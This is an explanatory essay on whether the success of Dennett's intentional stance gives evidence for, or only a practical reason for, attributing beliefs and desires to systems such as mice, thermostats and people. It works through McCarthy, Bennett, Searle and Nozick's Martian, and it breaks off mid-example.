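# Evidence or convenience: what justifies attributing beliefs and desires to a system

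## What it means to attribute beliefs and desires, and two kinds of reason for doing it

People predict and explain one another's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. They might say that a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. People talk the same way about dogs, chess programs and now language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. It involves treating a system as a rational agent and predicting its behavior by working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. The method often works very well, but philosophers disagree about whether its success is evidence that the system has those beliefs and desires or only a practical reason to talk as if it did.

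An attribution is the claim, or the working assumption, that a system has a particular belief, desire or goal. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. This doesn't require reflection. Someone who reaches for a mug without thinking still believes that the mug is there, and the content of that belief is that the mug is there. A belief is false when its content doesn't match the world. Desires have contents too, but *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a desire whose content doesn't match the world is merely unsatisfied.

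Attributing a belief is odder than reporting a weight because a belief has content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that people can believe in Poseidon or want a two-ton diamond, though neither exists. The wording of the attribution also matters. A man may hope his sister will marry Jones without hoping she will marry the Mad Strangler, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. Switching names can therefore make a report of the man's hope false, which it could not do to a report of Jones's weight.

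### One chess computer predicted in three ways

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stance through a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to know its next move.

In principle, the computer's opponent could predict its next chess move from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would mean tracing the energy of the typed input through every component until the machine printed its reply. Nobody would attempt this, because far too many physical variables matter. People take the physical stance towards computers mostly when something has gone wrong. For example, someone who knows nothing about chess or programming can predict that a flooded computer will not respond.

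The design stance takes much less effort. The opponent assumes that the machine will work as designed, gets hold of the program and follows its instructions by hand, without needing to know what the machine is made of. The opponent can also choose the level of detail, treating the computer as a collection of switches, of multipliers and dividers, or of larger routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. The prediction holds as long as no part breaks down.

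By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex even for their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still predict a program's move by working out the best one available. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine will work as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. Which move is best depends on the rules, the goals the opponent ascribes to the computer, and the information the computer has, which might include the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The prediction can fail if the program has a flaw, if no single move is best, or if the opponent is too poor a player to find the best one. Chess engines have long outplayed every human, so this last problem now affects everyone, but even a beginner can predict that an engine will not give away its queen for nothing. In *True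 Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance narrows the possibilities considerably even when it cannot pick out one move.

One person can take all three stances toward the same machine and switch between them without contradiction. In Dennett's example, the opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who redesigns the computer takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

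### Working out what a system ought to do

In Dennett's account of the intentional stance, we first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, we predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

Dennett gives the simple example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting on its left and cheese on its right. Because the mouse can see both, it ought to believe they are there. Mice need to eat and stay alive, so it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat. We can therefore predict that it will go right. Dennett notes that this prediction requires no knowledge of maze experiments or of this particular mouse's training.

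The steps don't explain how to decide what a system "ought" to believe, so Dennett supplies some rules. The predictor credits the system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no interest in it and so forms no belief about it. A false belief needs a special history, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust. For desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The predictor also assumes that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate if it does foolish things.

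McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, reduce the final step to one principle, that we should expect an agent to behave in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. The principle applies even when the beliefs are false. If the cheese were removed while the mouse was looking at the cat, we would still predict that the mouse goes right.

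There is some circularity in attributing beliefs and desires, because each attribution depends on the other. A mouse that runs to the right may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right, or it may detest cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left. Dennett accepts this interdependence. He bases the attributions on what the creature needs for survival, the regularities of its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Someone predicting the mouse's behaviour can settle what it wants before it moves, and the prediction can then fail, whereas someone who chose the beliefs and desires afterwards could make them fit any behaviour.

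### Evidential and prudential reasons

An evidential reason for an attribution makes the attribution more likely to be true. A prudential reason makes it worth adopting for its benefits, whether or not it is true. The distinction applies to beliefs on any subject. *The Ethics of Belief* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) illustrates it with a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are much more likely to do so. The patient wants to live and so has a prudential reason to expect survival, even though neither the patient nor the doctors have sufficient evidence for it.

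The patient's case is not clear-cut, because if confidence improves the odds, a patient who knows this and has become confident does have some evidence of survival. Another example from the same entry avoids this problem. A parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and the teenage son says it is incense. The parent knows that believing the son is a habitual drug user would badly damage their relationship. That is a good reason not to believe it, but it is not evidence about what he was smoking.

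Evidentialists deny that reasons like the parent's can ever settle what a person should believe. But Rinard (2018), in *Equal treatment for belief*, argues that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?", which would let benefits count. Even if Rinard is right and the parent should believe in the incense, that doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

Probability theory puts the point more exactly. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false:

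P(E | H) > P(E | not-H)

An observation is stronger evidence for a claim the more probable it is if the claim is true, relative to how probable it is if the claim is false. Thinking the worst of the son would do the same damage to the relationship whether or not he takes drugs, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the threat to the relationship is no evidence either way.

### What "useful" can mean

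People often defend attributing beliefs to a machine by saying that doing so is useful. They can mean that the attribution benefits the person who makes it, that it saves effort for a predictor with limited powers, or that it leads to correct predictions.

Benefits to the person making the attribution are the easiest to assess as evidence. Somebody who thinks of a robot vacuum cleaner as eager to please may feel less alone in the house, but would feel the same if the machine had no desires, so the ratio is again 1. Some benefits do depend on predicting the machine correctly. For example, a chess player may win more games against a program by attributing plans to it. The evidence for the attribution is then the player's correct predictions, and the extra wins add nothing to it.

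Correct predictions support attributing beliefs and desires to a system only against rival hypotheses that predict something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse that had noticed the cat and the cheese would go right 95 times in 100, and that a mouse that had noticed neither would go right half the time. Each run to the right then favours the attribution by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1, and ten independent runs in a row favour it by about 600 to 1. But these ratios only compare the attribution with the hypothesis that the mouse chooses at random. If a mouse with no beliefs, and a reflex that turns it away from anything cat-shaped, would also go right 95 times in 100, the same ten runs give no reason to prefer the attribution to the reflex. Much of the argument about machines is over whether some hypothesis without beliefs always predicts equally well.

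Saved effort is harder to classify. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) noted that anyone with the complete listing of a computer program could find out what it would do by simulating it, without any concept of belief. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, nevertheless gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to the program. For example, the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. The program's current state might not be observable, and what people did know about it might be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. A programmer might also find a fault faster by diagnosing a false belief before looking for the code responsible. By McCarthy's own account, all six reasons result from limits on what people can find out and work out.

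Saved effort is suspect as evidence because it depends on who is predicting. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat saves nothing by attributing beliefs about the temperature to it, and a Martian who could predict people by physics alone would save nothing by attributing beliefs to them. Dennett himself raises the objection that it seems intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He answers that people can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work if they did is a "perfectly objective" fact. This reply has some force, because even though the amount of effort saved varies with the observer, an attribution saves effort only if a short description gets the behaviour right, and whether it does depends on the system.

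McGregor and Chrisley support Dennett's side by arguing that even a scientist with no psychological concepts could use ordinary physical reasoning to arrive at something like beliefs and goals, if she knew how a thing's behaviour tended to turn out and what could affect it, but not how it worked inside. If they are right, the convenience of attributing beliefs and goals is not a quirk of human psychology, though it still depends on what the scientist does not know. One of McCarthy's six reasons also poses a problem for the sceptic, because ascribing beliefs may yield general statements about a program that no finite number of simulations could establish. McCarthy groups this limit on simulation with the other human limitations, but a faster computer would not remove it.

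### Believing an attribution and accepting it

A person can act on an attribution without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance, a voluntary decision to treat a question as settled for some practical purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives examples of acceptance without belief and of belief without acceptance. A scientist may base years of research on a theory that she does not believe is literally true. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is steady but refuse to take that for granted until he has checked, because a fall would be serious.

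A chess player who thinks "it wants my bishop" only needs to accept this as a working assumption during the game, and prudential reasons are enough to justify doing so. Dennett's early account fits this reading. In 1971 he called the decision to adopt the stance "pragmatic" and defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the system really has them, and wrote that the calculation comes out the same whether we call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Believing that the machine wants the bishop goes further, because a belief does not lapse when the game ends and it calls for evidence. What counts as evidence depends on what it is to have a belief.

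### Three views of what belief is

Representationalists hold that a belief requires an inner state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores a representation of the fact and stops thinking about it. Days later, a video about molluscs reminds Kai, who mentions the fact to a daughter. The stored representation helps to cause the remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept most of this picture, though they disagree about whether the representations are more like sentences or maps. On this view, successfully predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it is evidence that it has them, but the success might have another cause. Dennett, describing a blunt version of the position, compares having a belief to carrying a virus. Examining the inside of the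 head could in principle overrule everything the behaviour suggested.

Instrumentalists regard attributions as tools for prediction that need not describe anything real. Hard instrumentalists deny that there are any beliefs. Soft instrumentalists accept that beliefs are real in the way the equator is. We say something true about a country's location when we say it lies on the equator, even though no line is marked on the ground. For hard instrumentalists, successful prediction is evidence only that the tool works and will probably keep working, since they think there is no further fact it could support. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a passage in which Dennett sounds much like a hard instrumentalist, writing that the success of the stance is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs".

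Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best interpreted by attributing them. Dennett held this view by 1981, arguing that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He called his position a milder sort of realism, on which beliefs are real as objective patterns in behaviour but need not match separate items in the head. The evidence for them is therefore what the system does and would do, and its internal workings matter because they sustain the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this view differs from representationalism with the example of Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If nothing in his head resembles a stored representation, an interpretationist can still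 say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, but a strict representationalist has to deny it.

If interpretationists are right, the contrast between evidence and convenience changes. Being predictable in the way the mouse is, over a wide enough range of situations, is part of what believing is, rather than a clue to a belief hidden behind the behaviour. Similarly, being widely liked is part of what it is for a song to be popular. Ten runs are only a sample, so it remains to be tested whether the mouse would take a longer route if somebody blocked the short one, or wait for the cat to fall asleep. A simple reflex would fail such tests. An interpretationist would not count a mechanism that passed all of them as a rival to belief, so the hypothesis that cancelled out the ten runs would drop out of the comparison.

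The word "best" also brings convenience back in. Dennett defines the best interpretation as the most predictive one, regardless of how convenient it is for the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more demanding version of his view, in which the behaviour must be difficult to predict from the physical and design stances, and the intentional stance must capture it relatively simply. Difficulty and simplicity may both depend on who is predicting. If they do, and if belief requires them, then saving the predictor effort is part of what makes an attribution true.

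## The lectern and the thermostat

If predicting a thing's behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it is enough to make it a believer, almost anything might seem to qualify. Dennett raised this worry in a lecture, using the lectern in the room as his example. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, which is what it does.

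Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit that. We could just as well have said that it wants to travel but believes that the floor outside is on fire. A lectern with no beliefs at all would also stay where it is, so its staying there is not evidence for any of these attributions.

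Moving the lectern makes it obvious that its supposed beliefs and desires were tailored to its behaviour. An agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world would try to get back there, but a lectern wheeled into the corridor stays in the corridor. Someone could insist that it now believes the corridor is the centre, or that it is paralysed, but these attributions are also made to fit what the lectern has already done instead of predicting it.

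Dennett's reason refers to what "we" already knew, and it would be odd if the lectern's status depended on that. A visitor who had never seen furniture might learn something from hearing that the lectern wants to stay where it is. McCarthy's criterion avoids this problem by preferring the smaller of two sets of beliefs when one contains the other and both account equally well for everything a machine does. Neither a stone nor a lectern does anything that needs accounting for, so we should attribute no beliefs to either, whatever the observer already knows.

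### What a thermostat might believe

Unlike a lectern, a thermostat does something. McCarthy describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He attributes no beliefs to it about other subjects, such as the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs. McCarthy also considers giving it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, which would help anyone who suspected that the thermometer was faulty.

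Beliefs attributed to a thermostat, unlike the one attributed to the lectern, can lead to predictions that nobody built into them. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn that if the control is on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot, and the bed will be too cold. On a cold window sill, it will make the opposite mistake. A customer who has read this can predict what will happen if the control is next to a lamp, which the instructions don't mention.

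However, a description without beliefs leads to the same predictions. If the control reduces the heat whenever its sensor gets warm, it will do so on the radiator and next to the lamp. A cold bed is therefore no evidence that the control has a belief as well as a sensor. McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand thermostats and that the intellectual benefit of attributing them is "modest". He does claim that the beliefs stay the same across many possible thermostats while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. A bending metal strip and an electronic chip can both be in a state that means "too cold". But the rule "turn the heat on when the room is a degree too cold" covers both devices equally well, so this benefit comes from ignoring the mechanism and doesn't require beliefs.

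### How a thermostat could come to be about one room

Dennett at first allows the thermostat more beliefs than McCarthy does, about half a dozen. Some are about whether the room is too hot or too cold, others are about whether the boiler is running, and another is that turning on the boiler is the way to warm the room. He then withdraws most of these, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. With a different sensor and a different output, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

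Dennett says that one of the thermostat's states is about the boiler because the thermostat is connected to the boiler. If a plumber connected the thermostat to a float and a pump instead, the state that used to mean "the room is too cold" would mean "the tank is too low", though nothing inside the control mechanism would have changed.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. These additions would make the device much more complicated inside, especially if the eye were general-purpose and not just a detector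 of shivering. The device could also reach each belief-like state by several routes and use it as a premise in further reasoning.

With each addition, fewer things in the world could play the part of A, F, G and K. The original thermostat would work equally well in a room, a tank or a train, but the improved one would be useless in a tank, which has no shivering occupants and needs no fuel dealer. Dennett argues that eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because we cannot imagine anywhere else it would work.

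McCarthy compares the problem to breaking a cipher, and Dennett endorses the comparison. Three letters of ciphertext could stand for "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words, but a whole page almost never has two solutions, even though the codebreaker cannot prove that her solution is unique.

If somebody moved the improved device to Miami, it would also detect the change and end up in a different state, whereas the original thermostat cannot register whether it is controlling temperature or speed. This is what Dennett means when he says that a system's organisation can come to mirror its surroundings, or contain a representation of them. He attributes beliefs to a system before finding representations inside it. He says we find that the intentional stance works and then try to interpret some of the system's inner states as representations.

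This argument shows only what a system's beliefs are about, if it has any. A representationalist could agree that only one interpretation fits the improved thermostat and still want to look inside before calling its states beliefs. But the improvements make it more likely that looking inside would reveal beliefs, because states that the device can reach by inference and then reason from are much closer to what representationalists are looking for than the position of a metal strip.

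### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In his 1979 paper, McCarthy separates whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Legitimacy is easiest to establish for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but ascriptions are most useful for things we understand badly. The simple thermostat is therefore McCarthy's example of an ascription that is legitimate but hardly useful. He admits that he chose it partly to provoke people who regard all talk of machine beliefs as sloppy.

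Usefulness corresponds fairly well to prudential reasons, although the correct predictions that make an ascription useful may also be evidence for it. Legitimacy corresponds less well to evidential reasons, because it is a standard for the ascription to meet, and we need evidence to tell whether it does. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, we can infer that she has sensed the cold, that she will do something about it if she wants to be warm, and that she may be mistaken. The same inferences hold for the thermostat. We can usually also infer that Ann could mention the cold or put on a jumper, but we can't infer this about the thermostat. McCarthy accepts such gaps because he wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refuses to answer objections that a machine must also do something else before it can have any.

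McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and β(W, M, B) for the claim that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. In a good account, the machine believes the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, and new beliefs come from observation, communication or reasoning. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the account should contain no more beliefs than it needs. On his proposal, a machine believes p if every reasonably good account includes that belief. Whether an account is good depends partly on the world W, so one that gives a thermostat on a bedroom wall beliefs about a water tank is not good. McCarthy concludes that his three-belief account of a thermostat meets these criteria because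 the beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal, though the thermostat does no reasoning.

McCarthy used ascriptions of belief to diagnose a fault in his own heating. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he guessed that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Unlike the story about the lectern, these guesses could be refuted, and both were. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. But checking the guesses only tested one ascription against another. An engineer who had never used the word "believed" would have checked the same thermostats and found the same valve.

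At one point McCarthy decides what to ascribe by what is useful. If someone cuts the wires from a thermostat to the furnace, he would like to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help with the repair. His "excuse" is that we can think of the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts. That may be a good excuse, but wanting to make the repair easier is not evidence about what the thermostat knows.

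Despite this, McCarthy (1979) suggests in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that Dennett's justification may be "overly pragmatist", relying too much on practical success. He writes that it would help to point out that many other concepts have a similar basis, but that we really need an analysis of how beliefs are physically represented and why we can often ignore the details. Most of that analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that people think with their livers. He also expects concepts like belief to break down if we demand a definition that covers every possible case, because they have meaning only within approximate theories. The thermostat with cut wires may be a case the theory was never meant to cover.

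McCarthy also objects that Dennett requires too much. Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together, to an agent that is rational overall, whereas McCarthy suspects that a system could have beliefs without goals, or only a few of either. He compares Dennett's standard to starting the number system at 2 in order to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. Nobody needs arithmetic to deal with a single apple, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make its rules uglier. Similarly, nobody needs the concept of belief to deal with a thermostat, but McCarthy (1987), in *Themes from John Searle*, argues that only an arbitrary rule would deny it beliefs, because simple thermostats are continuous with much more complicated ones.

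His example of a complicated thermostat is a system that heats each room to suit whoever is in it. A child could be told that if she carries Grandpa's pipe into her bedroom, the system will think he is there and make the room as warm as he likes it. Without reading the manual, she could work out from this how to get a warmer room. The analogy with numbers is less convincing than this example. We count 1 as a number because it obeys the same laws as 2 and 3, but the sceptic doubts that a thermostat's states obey the same laws as beliefs.

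### Bennett's unity condition

Chemistry could in principle explain every movement an animal makes, and its principles are broader and more precise than those of everyday psychology. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers several answers to why we might still explain the movements by beliefs and desires. One is that we might not know the chemistry, which is close to McCarthy's reason. Another is that we might not need a justification, because people are free to look at animals however they like. Bennett complains that Dennett often sounds as if he means this. Bennett's own answer is that beliefs and desires can bring out a pattern that a chemical explanation would leave out. He thinks we are entitled to attribute them only when they unite behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation covers, which he calls the unity condition.

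Bennett describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so there are no varied cases for beliefs and desires to unite. Another animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, in response to various smells and sounds. The only thing these situations have in common is that the animal can do something in them to get food, and the only thing the movements have in common is that they get it. We cannot describe this pattern without mentioning food, and this justifies saying that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some.

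That description doesn't allow for mistakes by the animal, so Bennett loosens it. The animal's situation only has to resemble, to its senses, one in which it could get food. Its movement has to be one that would probably get it food if the situation were what it seemed.

The same test helps decide which belief or desire to attribute. Suppose a monkey's warning cry makes its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to think there is a leopard nearby, or it may just want them to climb. If climbing is all its cries ever bring about, the simpler desire is enough to explain them. But if the monkey also cries out when its companions could use the information in other ways, the cries have only the leopard in common, which favors attributing the desire to make them think one is nearby.

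By this standard, a simple thermostat has no beliefs. It has one kind of input, the temperature at its sensor, and one kind of output, the position of a switch. Bennett agrees with Dennett and McCarthy that the thermostat has the bare form of an agent that acts to bring about a goal. He thinks this puts it ahead of a vending machine, which does nothing to get coins into itself. But although the unity condition is a matter of degree, he says things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Bennett has no objection to artefacts as such, and Dennett's improved thermostat would do much better on this condition, because a shivering guest and a date in December share no physical feature that would explain why both should lead it to order fuel.

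Unity also provides the evidence we lacked for the simple thermostat. Suppose we have seen the food-seeking animal run, swim and climb for food, and it now has to dig for it. If the animal wants food and thinks digging will get it, we should expect it to dig. If it has a separate reflex for each thing we have seen it do, we have no particular reason to expect digging. If we invent a probability of digging of 0.6 for the first explanation and 0.05 for the second, seeing the animal dig would favour the attribution by 12 to 1. A sceptic could then add a digging reflex to the list, but that would tailor the explanation to a known result, as we did with the lectern.

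We still need some reason to expect the animal to dig, because its earlier successes might have been a coincidence. Bennett finds that reason in evolution and learning. The animal may have inherited many different mechanisms because each helped its ancestors get food, or it may have learned which movements get food in which circumstances. Either would make it reasonable to expect the animal to get food in ways we have not yet seen. He therefore suggests that Dennett drop the word "stance", which makes the matter sound more optional than Dennett himself believes it is.

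### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) mainly attacked the idea that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind, but he also responded to McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle, the best-known critic of thermostat beliefs, thought that no argument against them was needed. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so any theory that denies this is false. In his view, we speak metaphorically when we say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature, because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

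Searle then asked what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need content and conditions under which they were true, and they would have to be capable of being strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He added that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from livers.

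Some of these demands are too strong. A person's belief that there is a mug on the table is not usually anxious or superstitious, and a creature that never worried could still have it. The demand for content is harder to meet. A thermostat's "too cold" state seems to be correct in some conditions and mistaken in others, but by Dennett's own account the thermostat would have the same state if it were controlling a tank. What the state is about therefore depends on what somebody has connected the thermostat to, which fits Searle's view that the purposes involved are ours.

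In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He had never said that all machines have beliefs, and he excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. In his view, we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when the ascription meets criteria like his and is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system. Thermostats sometimes qualify. We might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy's restrictions answer the charge that minds would be everywhere, and he had already remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to ascribe beliefs to. But the candle example doesn't show that the thermostat literally has a belief, because the child would make the same prediction if "thinking"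 were a metaphor.

Dennett instead distinguishes minds from thermostats by how many connections they have to their surroundings. People have so many that almost nothing else could take the place of what their beliefs are about, whereas a thermostat has hardly any. Dennett insists that there is "no magic moment" between the two, but he thinks the difference in degree is so great that we learn very little about how a person works inside from understanding a thermostat. Searle could accept all of this and still deny that thermostats have beliefs, just as someone can deny that three grains of sand make a heap without knowing how many would. Bennett's unity condition gives Searle a reason to deny it that doesn't depend on what thermostats are made of.

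Neither Searle nor McCarthy changed his position much. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, told a radio audience that he had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the usual three, the last being that it's "just right in here", and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage. In his 1987 notes, McCarthy responded to objections like Searle's by introducing "weak" mental qualities, which are internal states related to behaviour in some of the ways that a person's beliefs and goals are. A thermostat could have a few of these and no other mental qualities. But McCarthy ended the notes by saying the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities was not clear to him.

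## The smart Martian who predicts people by physics alone

Engineers can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing beliefs to it, so its beliefs can seem like a mere convenience for people who don't know how it works. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if someone understood people as completely as engineers understand thermostats. Dennett reports this objection in *True Believers* and answers it over several pages.

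In Nozick's story, beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars. They resemble the intellect that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described, which could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. When they look at Wall Street, they see subatomic particles rather than brokers, buildings and bids. They can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average. They do this without supposing that a broker expects a price to rise, and without using the design stance.

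Dennett grants the Martians these powers, leaving aside what he calls the minor complications of quantum physics. He also admits that we cannot predict a trader's exact purchases and sales from the intentional stance, though we may be able to predict that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. So on Wall Street the Martians do far better than people who predict from beliefs and desires.

### The objection step by step

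Dennett states the objection in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The Martians can predict everything people do without attributing beliefs or desires to them.
2. Attributing beliefs and desires to people therefore gives an advantage only to predictors who know less than the Martians or calculate more slowly.
3. An advantage of this kind is merely prudential. It gives limited predictors a reason to talk about beliefs, but no evidence that anyone has them.
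4. Whether a person is a believer therefore lies in the eye of the beholder, and only if the beholder is as limited as we are.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. Even if successful predictions gave us no evidence of beliefs, people might still have them, and we might find the evidence by examining brains. The objector also has to assume that being a believer is nothing more than being worth treating as one. The objection therefore threatens Dennett, who says that being a true believer is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, but not representationalists, who reject the assumption.

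Dennett's reason for disqualifying the lectern makes the Martian a bigger problem for him. He disqualified it because treating it as a believer gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. As McGregor and Chrisley explain, treating people as believers gives the Martian no new predictive power either, so by this test a person would be a true believer relative to us but not relative to the Martian.

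Dennett first responds by separating the choice of a stance from the results of taking it. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free," he writes, but "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are perfectly objective. Similarly, a sailor needs a tide table and a Martian who can track every drop of water does not, but the table is equally accurate for both.

A predictor who has taken the stance also soon loses the freedom to choose what to attribute. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical account of treating a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether a true agent would need anything more. If we treat a system as having certain degrees of belief and it then receives new information through its senses, we should be able to treat it as having the degrees of belief that probability theory prescribes given that information. Whether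 this second attribution fits depends on the system, even though we chose the first.

This answers the charge that being a believer depends on who is looking, but only if Dennett stops relying on whether "we" gain anything from the intentional stance. It doesn't explain why the stance's success should matter to a Martian who has a better method. Dennett therefore also argues that a Martian who saw only particles would be missing something.

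### Five hundred shares and a spark plug

Dennett imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have dialled with the other hand or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it for him. These and countless other movements, by him or by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed "a real pattern in the world they are observing".

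Dennett compares an order for 500 shares to a spark plug. To understand an internal combustion engine, one has to realise that various devices could be screwed into the same socket and the engine would run just as well. Dennett thinks society has sockets too, where any way of ordering the 500 shares would have much the same effect. He also thinks that at some points what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a particular thing, and not on any other difference between them.

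Ignoring the details also lets us make a chain of predictions. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid KGB agent. We could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and dismiss him, that reporters would write about the news conference, and that readers would write letters about the editorials. We could predict all this without knowing who would type the letters or on what paper.

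However, Nozick's Martians need not miss the pattern in the share orders. They know the laws of physics, so they can calculate what the market would have done if the broker had used his other hand. Enough of these calculations would reveal a huge collection of movements with the same later effects. The Martians would have no particular reason from physics to run the calculations or group the results, but they could do both. Dennett makes only the conditional claim that they would be missing something *if* they did not also see us as intentional systems.

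The spark plug comparison also supports less than Dennett needs. It shows that things built differently can belong together because of what they do. But nobody thinks that spark plugs have beliefs, and a timer that placed an order for 500 shares every Monday would fit the same social socket as the broker. The claim about what people's next steps depend on is better evidence for belief. Suppose that brokers sell their General Motors shares after learning that the company is about to announce a loss. Some read it in a newspaper, some overheard it in a lift and some worked it out from the sales figures. Some sell by telephone and others send a clerk, but they all believe a loss is coming.

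This case satisfies Bennett's unity condition. According to *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the condition favours an attribution most when thousands of different mechanisms share the same pattern, as they do with the brokers. A Martian could follow each mechanism separately, but they would still be different mechanisms.

Dennett (1993) later offered the slogan "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything" in *Back from the Drawing Board*. This may seem to favour the Martians, since they can predict everything that happens, apparently leaving nothing for beliefs to explain. Dennett can answer that predicting each movement is not the same as explaining why other movements would have done just as well. The market would have reacted the same way to a different telephone call, and this is also a fact about what happens on Wall Street that no single prediction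 contains.

### The contest over Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett then sets up a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear", and repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle of alcoholic fluid in a paper bag.

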